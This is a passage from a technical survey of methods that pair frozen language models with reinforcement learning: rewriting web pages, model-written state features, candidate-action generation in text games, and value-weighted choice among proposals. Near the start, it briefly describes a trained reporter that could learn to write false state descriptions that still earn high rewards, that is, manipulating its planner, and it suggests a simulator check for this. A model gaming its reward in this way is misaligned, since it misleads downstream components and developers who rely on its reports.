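The reasoning model used in training also affected what the vision model learned to write. A weak one led to overlong descriptions that sometimes included wrong solutions, and average accuracy was 51.9%. A strong one led to short descriptions, probably because it could often answer correctly when details were missing, and accuracy was 51.3%. A model of middling ability gave the best accuracy, 53.2%, even though all three tests used the strong model to answer the questions. It may therefore be a mistake to train a reporter with the most capable planner available, since that planner can succeed despite the reporter's omissions and leave them undetected.

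The gains carried over to several reasoning models not used in training, which is good evidence that the descriptions became more informative and did not just exploit one model's quirks. A developer with a simulator can check this more directly by comparing the descriptions with the true state. If they are often false but still earn high rewards, the reporter has learned to manipulate its planner.

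### Rewriting web pages at every step

A text-only agent can read a web page's underlying text, but it may have to find one button among hundreds of lines of labels and menus. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents*, trained a module called LCoW to rewrite each page before a frozen agent reads it. One round of training works as follows:

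1. Run an agent on the training tasks and keep the runs that succeed.
2. For each page in those runs, sample several rewritten versions from the module.
3. Show each version to several frozen agents. Its score is the number of agents that choose the same action as the successful run.
4. Fine-tune the module to imitate the version with the highest score.

Using several agents in step 3 makes it harder for the module to adapt to the quirks of one. The table gives the success rates on 500 online shopping tasks, after three rounds of training, and on 165 office tasks, after one round:

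| Agent | Shopping, original pages | Shopping, rewritten pages | Office, original pages | Office, rewritten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.8% | 50.6% | 38.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 43.6% | 62.8% | 11.5% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.6% | 59.8% | 44.8% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (not used in training) | 34.2% | 59.6% | 26.1% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (not used in training) | not reported | not reported | 1.2% | 37.0% |

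A poor translator can lower an agent's success rate. After one round of training, GPT-4o completed 27.8% of the shopping tasks, fewer than with the original pages. GPT-4o and Claude also did worse on shopping when they rewrote the pages for themselves than when they used the originals, so the later gains came from training and not just from shorter pages.

Some of those gains probably come from the module suggesting what to do rather than describing the page. An 8-billion-parameter model that almost never succeeded alone reached 37.0% on the office tasks with the module, which suggests that the module was making part of the decision. The scoring rewards a strong hint as much as a clear description. If every version of a page scores zero, the module tries again with the correct action added to its input, which makes hints even more likely. Hints are fine if only the success rate matters, but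 the agent may follow the module's mistakes instead of detecting them.

The module must rewrite every page before the agent can act, so each step takes longer. It also didn't generalise to a wide range of unfamiliar page elements. On another set of web tasks, however, GPT-4o gained about six percentage points on both the task types used in training and new ones.

A translator can also condense the agent's history. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a learned summary in place of the full history, which grows with every step. The agent succeeded about as often with the summary as with the full history, and in one comparison the learned summary beat a fixed language-model summariser on all six families of tasks. The search for short summaries worked better for some kinds of task than for others.

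### Asking the model for code instead of descriptions

In the second job, the language model translates for a policy. Calling a large model at every step would be far too slow for a simulated robot that needs a million steps of training. LESR, from Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this by having GPT-4 write a Python function that does the translation. The function F takes the numbers that describe the state and calculates new ones that are relevant to the task. The policy then receives both:

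π(a | s, F(s))

In a simple maze, for example, the original state contains the coordinates of the agent and the target, and the function adds the distance between them. A neural network could compute this distance from the coordinates, but it would have to learn how from experience.

GPT-4 first reads a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. It writes several versions of F, each with a second function that gives the policy extra rewards based on the new features. The software trains a policy briefly with each pair of functions and sends the results back to GPT-4, which writes improved versions. The software then uses the best pair for a full training run. The policy never calls GPT-4 during training or when acting, so the translation adds almost no computation per step.

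The feedback to GPT-4 includes the *Lipschitz constant*, which measures how sharply the reward can change between similar states:

largest value of |r₁ − r₂| / ‖s₁ − s₂‖

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in two states, and the denominator is the distance between the states. A lower value means that states with similar descriptions have similar rewards, which makes the reward easier for a network to learn. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the constant was 560 with the original state and 168 with GPT-4's features.

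Wang and colleagues compared LESR with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that LESR also uses to train its policies, on two sets of simulated robot tasks, MuJoCo and Gym-Robotics. After a million steps, LESR's total reward was 29% higher on average across five MuJoCo tasks. Its average success rate on Gym-Robotics was 30 percentage points higher. One task in each set accounts for much of the improvement. LESR's reward was 93% higher on Swimmer, which uses a snake-like robot, and 7% to 23% higher on the other four MuJoCo tasks. In FetchPush, where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, LESR succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 7% for TD3.

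Much of LESR's gain over TD3 on MuJoCo comes from faster learning. After only 300,000 steps, LESR led by 91% on average, and TD3 then partly caught up.

The extra rewards alone could explain these results, so Wang and colleagues also tested the new features without them. The features raised the total reward on MuJoCo by 24%, most of the gain from using both. On Gym-Robotics, they improved results only on FetchPush, by 71 points, and left the other five tasks unchanged or slightly worse. The features are therefore useful by themselves in some tasks, but in others the policy also needs more frequent rewards before it can learn anything.

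Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, found a similar split with a later method, LIMEN. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes programs for the observations and the rewards, and an evolutionary search improves them over 30 attempts, testing each promising version by training new policies with it. In a grid world where the agent has to place one object beside another, improving both programs gave 99% success, and improving only the rewards gave 19%. When a robot arm had to follow a moving point, improving only the rewards gave 70%, improving both gave 45%, and improving only the observations gave 0%.

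Translation may be less valuable than the grid-world result suggests. The agent normally sees a 7 × 7 area, but the program can read the simulator's full 9 × 9 grid, so some of the gain may come from information missing from the agent's normal view. The search is also unreliable on hard tasks. Of five runs on the hardest grid world, two found programs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

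Both LESR and LIMEN need the state as labelled numbers, which a simulator provides, rather than as camera images. *LERO* (2025) applies model-written code to teams of agents, using it to work out the overall situation from what each agent observes.

### Translating a person's instructions

A language model can also translate what a person wants into a form that a trained policy can use. This takes one model call per instruction rather than one per step. Cao and colleagues describe systems in which the model translates requests, however they are phrased, into one simple task language, so the policy doesn't have to learn ordinary English.

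The translation is harder if the policy learned its own categories. In *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025), a simulated robot divided a maze into regions as it learned, starting with a few large ones and splitting them over time. Four language models had to turn directions such as "turn left" into a sequence of regions, and were scored from 0 to 1 on overlap with a correct sequence. All four scored 1 with the coarsest map, but with the finest map their scores ranged from 0.34 for Claude 3.7 to 0.89 for Grok.

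In another environment, the robot had to push a block into a pit and use it as a bridge. OpenAI's o3-mini did badly on the part of the route after the push because it didn't account for the change the block had made. Ma and colleagues didn't measure whether the robot reached its goal. Newer models would probably do better, but the mismatch can still arise with any model, since a policy's categories may change during training and leave the translator using outdated categories.

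### When two states get the same description

A translator in either direction can leave out a fact that the next part needs. Zhou, Du and Li (2024), in *Reflect-RL*, which trains language models to act in text environments, set a strict requirement. If p(s) is the text that describes state s, then

p(s₁) ≠ p(s₂) whenever s₁ ≠ s₂

Suppose the robot's reporter describes all three of these situations as "liquid on the table":

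| Situation | Share of spills | Reward for using the sponge | Reward for using the dustpan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Water with broken glass | 30% | 0 | 1 |

A policy that observed the table directly could earn 1 every time, but one that receives only the description has to treat all the spills alike. Its best choice is always to use the sponge, which earns 0.7 on average. A better planner or a longer training run can't raise this average, because the description doesn't distinguish the cases. The policy learns that the sponge has a value of 0.7, as if the failures were random, when the value is 1 in some states and 0 in others.

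For a single decision, the best average reward available from a set of descriptions d is

Σ P(d) · max over a of E[r(s, a) | d]

where P(d) is the probability of each description and E averages over the states that share it. The cost of translation is the difference between this and E[max over a of r(s, a)], the average for a policy that knows the exact state. Here it is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Giving water and coffee the same description does no harm, since the sponge is right for both. The requirement in *Reflect-RL* is therefore stricter than this task needs. It is enough for states with the same description to share a best action. In a longer task, the best action must account for later rewards, and the translator must also keep any fact that will matter later and can't be observed again.

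Meeting the strict requirement doesn't guarantee good performance either. In the LCoW experiments, agents did worse with the original web pages than with the rewritten ones, even though the originals contained more information. A translator has to keep the facts that affect the decision and present them in a form that the next component can use.

LESR largely avoids the conflict by giving the policy the original state as well as the new features, so different states always stay different. Performance fell when Wang and colleagues removed the original state and kept only the features. LIMEN's policy sees only what the program returns, so it runs a greater risk of confusing different states. A reporter with a fixed set of statements can separate states into at most as many groups as it has statements. Two statements were enough for Dasgupta and colleagues, whose planner needed a single yes-or-no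 fact. If the planner's choice had depended on two such facts, one report could not have covered all four combinations.

### How to test for lost information

A fall in the overall success rate is a weak test, because agents vary so much from run to run. The agent with the full history in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* scored anywhere from 0.42 to 0.92 in different runs of the same test. With a simulator, a developer can look for harmful descriptions directly:

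1. Save the full state next to every description, in failed runs as well as successful ones.
2. Group the states for which the next part receives exactly the same input. Include any earlier text in its prompt, since this may contain the missing fact.
3. Reset the simulator to each state in a group, try every plausible action several times, and record the average return.
4. Compare the return from the best single action for the whole group with the return from choosing the best action for each state separately.

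A gap in step 4 is the performance lost by using a shared description. In the spill example, the scores would be 0.7 for the group and 1 for the separate choices. The developer should use one set of trials to choose the actions and another to score them. Otherwise a lucky trial can make an action look better than it is and produce a false gap.

Long descriptions rarely match word for word, so the grouping in step 2 may find no matches. In that case, the developer can train two small classifiers to predict the best action, one from the full state and the other from the description. If the first is right 98% of the time on new examples and the second only 70%, the translator has probably dropped something important or made it hard to extract. If both reach 98% but the robot still makes mistakes, the planner is receiving the information it needs but not using it, as happened with the 7-billion-parameter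 planner in the conditional task.

The developer can also ask a text-only model questions that it can answer only from the description. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model that can't see the image uses the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about it, and the model's accuracy is the caption's training reward. For the robot, the questions should cover facts that change the right action, such as whether there is broken glass. The developer can't reset a real kitchen at will, but can set up 20 spills with glass and 20 without, and check whether the descriptions differ.

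If the test finds a missing fact, the simplest repair is to add it to the translator's instructions or its list of possible statements. But some information is hard to put into words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) measured what a language model loses when it receives a chess engine's evaluation as text, and recovered most of the loss by training the model to read the engine's internal vectors instead.

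## Getting a usable set of candidate actions from the model

A learner with a good description of the state can still face far too many possible actions. The text adventure game Zork I recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, most of them nonsense such as "eat troll with egg". A frozen language model can narrow these down to a few dozen plausible commands, so a downstream module only has to learn which of those commands earn points.

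The software gets suggestions from the model, turns them into commands that the environment accepts, removes those that would do nothing, and keeps k of the rest. The best action can get lost at any step, so a developer should check each one before training a chooser.

### Scoring, sampling and beam search

If the environment supplies a list of valid actions, the model can score each one. The probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

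P(a|s) = P(a₁|s) · P(a₂|s, a₁) · …

The software keeps the k commands with the highest scores. When the score is the product of the token probabilities, short commands tend to score higher, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Many systems therefore use the average log-probability per token instead.

Sampling needs only text output, but separate calls often return the same answer. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 18 language models to collect 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended requests. Asking for one answer per call gave 13.7 distinct answers on average. Asking the model to list every answer it could gave 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. The requests were general, such as suggesting a title for a memoir, but a developer sampling game commands can expect a similar trade-off.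 The longer list is usually better for a module that chooses among the candidates.

At each step, beam search with a beam of 40 extends every partial command by each possible token and keeps the 40 most probable results. No two commands in the final list have the same wording, but the same input always produces the same list. If the right command is missing, it will still be missing when the agent returns to that situation, whereas sampling again could produce it.

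| Method | Access needed | Cost per decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a fixed list | List of valid actions, and probabilities for text the developer supplies | One scored command for every action on the list | Slow with a long list |
| Sampling | Text output only | k short replies, or one long reply | Duplicates and invalid commands |
| Beam search | Token probabilities at every step, which usually means holding the weights | One pass per token for the whole beam | Fixed list with many near-synonyms |

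Yan and colleagues compared scoring with sampling in ALFWorld, using a 7-billion-parameter model and no chooser. Sampling free text and converting it to a command solved 19% of the tasks, and scoring the list solved none. This is weak evidence against scoring, because their formula picks each action with a probability proportional to e^P(a|s). P(a|s) is at most 1, so the formula removes most of the difference between the model's probabilities. If the model gave one of 50 actions a probability of 1, the formula would pick that action only about 5% of the time.

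### Turning free text into commands

A model can suggest an invalid command even when the valid ones are in its prompt. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the task was to put a phone on an armchair, and the prompt listed ten allowed actions. The model's first suggestion was "take cd 2 from sidetable 2", which was not one of them. Yan and colleagues use simple rules to convert such text into valid commands, which works if the environment has only a few kinds of command.

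With thousands of commands, software can look for the one closest in meaning. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, did this in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 47,522 possible action steps. A small language model turns each step into a vector in advance. When the planning model suggests a phrase x, the software computes, for every action a,

score = cos(f(x), f(a)) + β · L(x)

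Here f gives the vector for a piece of text, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. L(x) is the planning model's average log-probability per token for x, and β sets the weight of L(x). The software chooses the action with the highest score across all sampled phrases, or stops the plan if no score reaches a threshold. It adds the chosen action to the prompt in its official wording, so the model continues from the action the agent will actually take.

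With the language model Codex, the share of executable plans rose from 18% to 79%. Two other changes contributed, but removing only the mapping lowered the share to 31%. However, the share of plans that people judged correct fell from 65% to 55%, a loss that a developer would miss by measuring only whether commands run. The mapping handled compound instructions badly, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and the threshold ended some plans too early.

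A mapped command can also be valid in general but impossible at the moment, such as taking milk from a closed fridge. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) reduces such errors by also scoring how well each command fits the objects in the scene.

### Removing commands that do nothing

In a text game, an admissible action is one that the game understands and that changes its state. If T(s, a) is the state after action a, the condition is

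T(s, a) ≠ s

Jericho, a collection of text games for testing learning agents, can list the admissible actions. It combines the game's verbs with the objects present, tries each combination, and restores the saved game after each one. This takes at least as long as running a small language model, and most other environments have no such function.

The definition also excludes actions that only provide information. A robot searching for a sponge needs to look into a drawer, even though looking may not change the state. A filter for such a robot should keep any action that changes either the state or the information available to the robot.

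### CALM: 30 suggestions per move

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, built all these steps into a system for Jericho games. CALM, short for Contextual Action Language Model, is GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, further trained on 426 transcripts of people playing text games. The transcripts cover 590 games but none of those in the main test, and the players often made mistakes. After this training, GPT-2 stays frozen while a separate network learns each test game:

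1. GPT-2 reads the previous observation, the previous command and the current observation, which includes the player's location and possessions.
2. Beam search with a beam of 40 produces commands, and the software keeps the top 30.
3. A small text classifier predicts from the game's reply whether a command is admissible, and the software drops those that fail.
4. A Q-network called DRRN scores the remaining commands, and the software samples one, favouring high scores.

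The filter removes many commands, leaving between 7 and 14 in one stretch of nine moves in Zork I. But the classifier uses the game's reply to classify a command, so the system has to try the command first. This is safe only if the software can undo the result.

DRRN encodes the observation o and the command a separately, then combines them:

Q(o, a) = g(f_o(o), f_a(a))

Here f_o and f_a are networks that encode text, and g turns their outputs into one number. DRRN takes the command as an input, so it can score any text that GPT-2 proposes, whereas a network with one output per action would need a fixed list of actions. DRRN trains on the game's rewards for a million steps, using Q-learning restricted to the proposed commands.

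Yao and colleagues tested CALM on 28 Jericho games and divided each score by the game's maximum:

| System | Receives Jericho's list of admissible actions | Average normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| CALM with DRRN | No | 9.4% |
| NAIL (hand-written rules) | No | 5.6% |
| KG-A2C | During training | 10.8% |
| DRRN alone | Yes | 13.0% |
| CALM with a random chooser | No | 1.8% |

CALM scored 69% higher than NAIL, the previous best method without the list. It also beat both methods that use the list on 8 of the 28 games, although only three of those wins were large. In Detective, it scored 290 points, compared with 208 for KG-A2C and 198 for DRRN. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM learns faster in such games because it leaves out commands that are admissible but useless, such as "throw egg at sword".

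CALM scored zero in nine games. In one of them, Pentari, KG-A2C scored 51 points and DRRN scored 27. This suggests that CALM's candidates lacked a necessary command, though failed exploration could also explain the zero.

Without training on the human transcripts, GPT-2 failed to produce commands that the games could parse. Training on ordinary text also helped, since the average score fell to 6.8% with a GPT-2 trained only on the transcripts.

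### Precision and recall

Suppose A is the set of admissible actions in a state and C is the set of k candidates. *Precision* is the share of candidates that are admissible, and *recall* is the share of admissible actions that are among the candidates:

precision = |A ∩ C| / k

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

A third measure, *best-action recall*, is more useful because a chooser needs only one good action. It is the share of states in which the candidates include the best action. Yao and colleagues calculated all three measures on Jericho's walkthroughs, which are command sequences that win the games, and treated the walkthrough's next command as the best action.

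In one state from Zork I, the player has just climbed down into a dark cellar, carrying a lantern. The walkthrough's next command is "turn on lantern". GPT-2's 30 candidates include "sing", "sleep" and "turn off lamp", but not that command. Only "north", "south" and "east" are among the 15 admissible actions listed. Precision is therefore 10% (3/30), recall is 20% (3/15), and best-action recall is zero. But exact matching is slightly too strict, because it counts "drop sword" as wrong when the list contains "put down sword".

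The top 15 candidates contained about 30% of the admissible actions, averaged over the 28 games. Increasing the number of candidates from 15 to 30 raised recall by about 10 percentage points but lowered precision. A simpler model, which counts word pairs in the transcripts, did equally well with 15 candidates but gained little from more. With 30 candidates, GPT-2 included the best action in 20% more states than the simpler model did, mainly because it could produce longer commands such as "open case with key".

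### How many candidates to keep

CALM's game scores rose sharply with k and then levelled off:

| k | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 9.6% |
| 30 | 9.4% |
| 40 | 9.2% |

With 10 candidates, most are common commands such as "east". The differences between 20, 30 and 40 candidates are too small to matter, especially since Yao and colleagues ran most of these versions only once per game. The best number of candidates also varied between games. *PriorZero* (2026), a later system for Jericho games, sets the number of actions separately for each game, from 12 for Detective to 55 for Zork I.

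Too many candidates can also hurt a chooser trained with fewer. Yan and colleagues trained a Q-function on 5 proposals per step, and it solved 62% of familiar ALFWorld tasks with 5 proposals, 77% with 10 and 65% with 15. They suggest that a very long list includes actions that were absent from the Q-function's training and whose value it may overestimate. This explanation is plausible but far from established, because the fall from 77% to 65% is only about three tasks.

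### Testing the candidates before training a chooser

A developer can measure best-action recall without training anything:

1. Collect states with a known good action, from walkthroughs, demonstrations or successful runs. Add states that follow mistakes, since a new agent will spend much of its time in them.
2. Run the full process on each state, with the same prompt, mapping, filter and k as in training.
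3. In a simulator, execute the known action and each candidate from the same saved state. Count a success if any candidate does at least as well, so that synonyms and alternative solutions count.
4. Repeat with larger values of k until recall stops rising.
5. For each miss, find out whether the model never suggested the action, the mapping changed it, or the filter removed it.

With 100 states and a recall of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem. Even at 90% recall, if a task needs 20 particular actions in a row and misses are independent, all 20 are available only 12% of the time. Real tasks are often easier than this, because an agent may find another route or get a second chance. The coverage formula can't replace this test for beam search, because the candidates aren't independent samples.

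If the developer has already trained a chooser, its highest score during training gives another check on the candidate sets. Yao and colleagues recorded this score for CALM's agent. If DRRN had learned to repeat its best attempts reliably, the average would have been 14.7% instead of 9.4%. The candidate sets therefore allowed an average of at least 14.7%, and the shortfall of more than a third came from DRRN's learning, not from candidate generation.

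### Why GPT-2 stayed frozen during play

Yao and colleagues chose not to update GPT-2 during reinforcement learning because it might overfit to one game and lose its general knowledge of how people play. The same frozen model can also propose actions for every game, so only the small Q-network has to change.

*Language Model-In-The-Loop* (Sudhakar, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice on ten Jericho games by regularly training GPT-2 on moves from the game in progress. The average score rose from 20.1% to 24.0% when training favoured moves that earned points or took the player to a new location. Training on all moves alike lowered the score to 19.1%. The selection relied on location data that the game framework provides but an ordinary player doesn't see.

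The concern about overfitting was justified. When Sudhakar and colleagues continued training the GPT-2 model from Zork I on another game, Inhumane, the system scored 0, compared with 24.8 for the original CALM. Results on three other games were mixed. Updating the proposer therefore makes sense for a developer who has the weights and cares about one environment, but a shared proposer should stay frozen.

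GPT-2 played poorly on its own. When it chose its most likely command without DRRN, it averaged 1.1% both with and without the extra training, so it was useful only as a source of candidate commands.

### What newer models propose

Current models no longer need transcripts to write valid commands. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 54 Jericho games with a short general prompt and no list of actions. The games returned a parser error for 9.7% of commands from strong models without extended reasoning, and for 6.9% from models with it. These rates exclude commands that a game understands but that change nothing, so they don't measure imprecision.

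The scores have risen too. GPT-6 Astra reached 24.9% of the available points within 100 commands and 66.9% within 500. It had no chooser, and Cui and colleagues did not train it on the games. CALM's 9.4% came from fewer games and a different scoring method, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is large. Part of the improvement comes from memory. On its first move in Zork I, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included "I know the classic walkthrough". A developer with an unfamiliar environment should therefore measure candidate recall there and not rely on scores from famous games.

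Small models still benefit from a list of valid actions. Adding one to Qwen3-8B's prompt raised its score on TextWorld, a set of simpler text games, from 18% to 39%. Comparisons between two systems are therefore not very informative unless both receive the same list.

Newer models can also cause a formatting problem that GPT-2 didn't have because its outputs were short. Without a tool for submitting actions, several recent Claude models often wrote a command and then invented the game's reply. In one check of Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 responses did this, and the average score on matching games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Requiring the model to submit each candidate through a tool call prevents this, and is safer than extracting commands from the text afterwards.

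Choosing good actions throughout a long game is still harder than writing a valid command. Cui and colleagues found repeating cycles of actions in more than half of the runs by the strong models they studied in detail, whether or not the models used extended reasoning. Adding more candidates won't break such a cycle unless some part of the system learns that the repeated actions make no progress.

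## Choosing among the model's proposals with a learned value function

When the candidate set includes a good action, a downstream chooser still has to pick it, using values it has learned from earlier attempts.

### Usefulness times the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and SayCan gives each skill two numbers. A frozen language model supplies the probability that the skill's name comes next in a plan for the user's request. A value function supplies the probability that the skill will succeed in the current scene. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

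p(skill | request) · p(success | scene, skill)

Multiplying is correct if a successful skill makes progress with probability p(skill | request) and a failed skill makes none. After each skill runs, the software adds the skill's name to the prompt and scores every skill again, until "done" has the highest product.

The reward is 1 if a skill succeeds and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value function's estimate of the average return is also an estimate of the probability that the skill succeeds. Ahn and colleagues used temporal-difference learning to train their value function in a simulator.

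The table shows the spill example with invented numbers. The user has asked for help with a spilled drink, and no sponge is in view.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

If the robot followed the language model's scores alone, it would try to grasp a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying each score by the value function's estimate of success makes it look for a sponge first. When the robot reaches the sponge, the model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.70 and "go to the table" 0.20. If the estimated chances of success are 80% for picking up the sponge and 90% for going to the table, the products are 0.56 and 0.18, so the robot picks up the sponge.

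With a gripper that works only 20% of the time, picking up the sponge scores 0.14, and the robot goes to the table without it. The value function covers only the next skill, so its score doesn't reflect how arriving without the sponge affects the rest of the task. A Q-function for the whole task would include that effect.

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 requests in a replica of the kitchen, using PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, compared with 67% without the value function. With the value function, the robot completed 74% of the requests. In the real kitchen, raters judged 81% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 60% of the requests.

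That difference is 17 plans, five of them from the 11 requests that tested whether the system considered the current scene. On the 15 longest tasks, the value function added just one correct plan, because most failures there came from the language model ending the plan too early. SayCan also has trouble when a skill fails despite a high value, since the prompt then lists the failed skill as if the robot had done it.

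The learned part of SayCan was smaller than the formula suggests. Only "pick up" used a learned value, which Ahn and colleagues rescaled by hand so that values of 0.2 or less became 0 and values of 0.5 or more became 1. They based the score for "go to" on distance, and fixed the score for "put down" at 1 and for "done" at 0.1. The experiment is good evidence for combining a language model with information about the scene, but weaker evidence for learning that information by reinforcement.

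### A general rule for combining the model with a Q-function

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan and colleagues derive a similar rule for whole tasks. Let O = 1 mean that the attempt ends well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action, given that the attempt ends well, is

p(a | s, O = 1) ∝ p(O = 1 | s, a) · M(a|s)

Here M(a|s) is the frozen model's probability for the action, known as the *prior*. Yan and colleagues take the chance of ending well to be proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), which gives the policy

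π*(a|s) = M(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large α leaves the model's preferences almost unchanged, and a small α favours the action with the highest Q. SayCan's product has the same form, with a skill's chance of success in place of the exponential, although SayCan always takes the top skill instead of sampling.

With prompt 1 from the three-prompt example, the model picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their values are 1, 0.4 and 0. If α is 0.5, the rule changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.38 and 0.10. If α is 0.1, the probability of A rises above 0.99.

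The software can apply the rule without the value of M(a|s) by sampling k proposals from the model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). An action that the model favours appears more often among the proposals, so it has more chances of being picked. As k grows, each action's share of the proposals approaches M(a|s), so the procedure converges to the rule.

This argument depends on keeping duplicate proposals. If the software removes them, an action that the model proposed nine times counts the same as one it proposed once, and the prior affects only which actions are on the list. This may be desirable if the Q-function is accurate, but it discards useful information early in training, when the Q-function's estimates are still poor.

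A small k also limits the result. Five samples from prompt 1 include A only 67% of the time, so the procedure can't pick A more often than that, even though the rule with α = 0.1 would almost always pick it.

### The same rule as a penalty for leaving the model

The rule is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose a policy π earns its average Q-value but pays a penalty for differing from the model:

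Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − α KL(π ‖ M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|s)/M(a|s)) over actions drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Rearranging the definition of π* gives

Q(s, a) = α log(π*(a|s)/M(a|s)) + α log Z(s)

Putting this into the objective turns it into

α log Z(s) − α KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero, so the best choice is π = π*. For a given Q-function, choosing among single proposals therefore has the same target policy as training with a KL penalty. The same is true of choosing among the whole attempts that Hwang and colleagues sample.

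Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, use this penalty in a planning algorithm called LINVIT. They conclude that the algorithm needs less data when the language model is already close to the best policy. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't show it, because the number of episodes in the theorem depends on the length of the task, the number of states and actions, and the required precision, but not on the divergence between the model and the best policy. It does show that a suitably small penalty lets the algorithm get as close to the best policy as the developer wants, even if the language model is poor.

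### Learning the values by acting

DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Yan and colleagues' version, DQN-Prior, restricts it to the model's proposals. One step of training works as follows:

1. The frozen model proposes five actions for the current state, and simple rules turn them into valid commands.
2. The software picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), carries it out, and stores the state, action, reward and next state.
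3. The model proposes five actions for the next state, C_k(s′).
4. The trainer adjusts the Q-function to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)², where

y = r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ in C_k(s′), and Q_old is the Q-function before the update. Ordinary DQN takes the maximum over every available action, so it can give a state a high value because of an action the language model would never propose.

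The Q-function uses a second frozen language model, BERT, to turn the text of the state and action into a vector. A small network, the only part that is trained, turns that vector into a number. In ALFWorld, Yan and colleagues set α to 0.01, which makes a proposal about 150 times as likely to be chosen as one whose Q-value is 0.05 lower, so sampling is almost the same as taking the proposal with the highest value.

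DQN-Prior learned faster than ordinary DQN in ALFWorld, where a state can have up to 50 actions and the only reward comes at the end. It also learned faster in two games with small action spaces, Frozen Lake (a grid game with four moves) and the salad task in Overcooked (a text-based cooking game that allows at most eight actions at a time). The language model couldn't solve either game by itself. Because these games have so few actions, the prior must also help by steering early attempts towards sensible sequences, not only by shortening a long list.

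A weak model can instead hurt performance. In *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Yan, Ou and colleagues (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter model on the same salad task. Even with ten proposals per step, choosing among the model's proposals worked worse than choosing from all the available actions. They think this happened because the proposals didn't reliably include the best action.

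Yan and colleagues' 2024 paper also used the KL penalty to train Flan-T5 small as a policy, guided by the frozen model's proposals. The method did about as well as DQN-Prior on an ALFWorld task but was more sensitive to the choice of α. Once trained, the policy runs without the large model, which could matter more than a small difference in score if each call to that model is expensive.

### Learning the values from stored attempts

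Q-learning is riskier when a developer has records of past attempts but can't make new ones. If the Q-function overrates an action that isn't in the records, no new attempt can correct the mistake, and the maximum in y passes it back to the values of earlier states.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, deals with this by lowering the values of actions in general and raising the value of the recorded action. Yan and colleagues' version, CQL-Prior, minimises the average of

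β [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ (Q(s, a) − y)²

The sum runs over the proposals a′ in C_k(s), whereas ordinary CQL sums over every action. The number β, set to 5, controls the strength of the first term.

The table gives average reward on one type of ALFWorld task and on the Overcooked salad task for different amounts of data. In Overcooked, the agent earns 0.2 for chopping each of two ingredients and 1 for delivering the salad, and loses 0.001 per step. A perfect run therefore scores just under 1.4, and these numbers aren't success rates.

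| Task and data | DQN | CQL | Imitation | DQN-Prior | CQL-Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Salad, 1,000 examples | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Salad, 4,000 examples | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Salad, 8,000 examples | 0.32 | 0.32 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Salad, 12,000 examples | 0.32 | 0.32 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
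| Salad, 24,000 examples | 0.32 | 1.33 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With about 1,000 examples, CQL-Prior scored 1.01 and ordinary CQL scored 0.32. An agent scores roughly 0.32 if it chops both ingredients but never delivers the salad. If every CQL-Prior run either failed in this way or delivered the salad and scored 1.33, CQL-Prior delivered it in about two-thirds of its runs.

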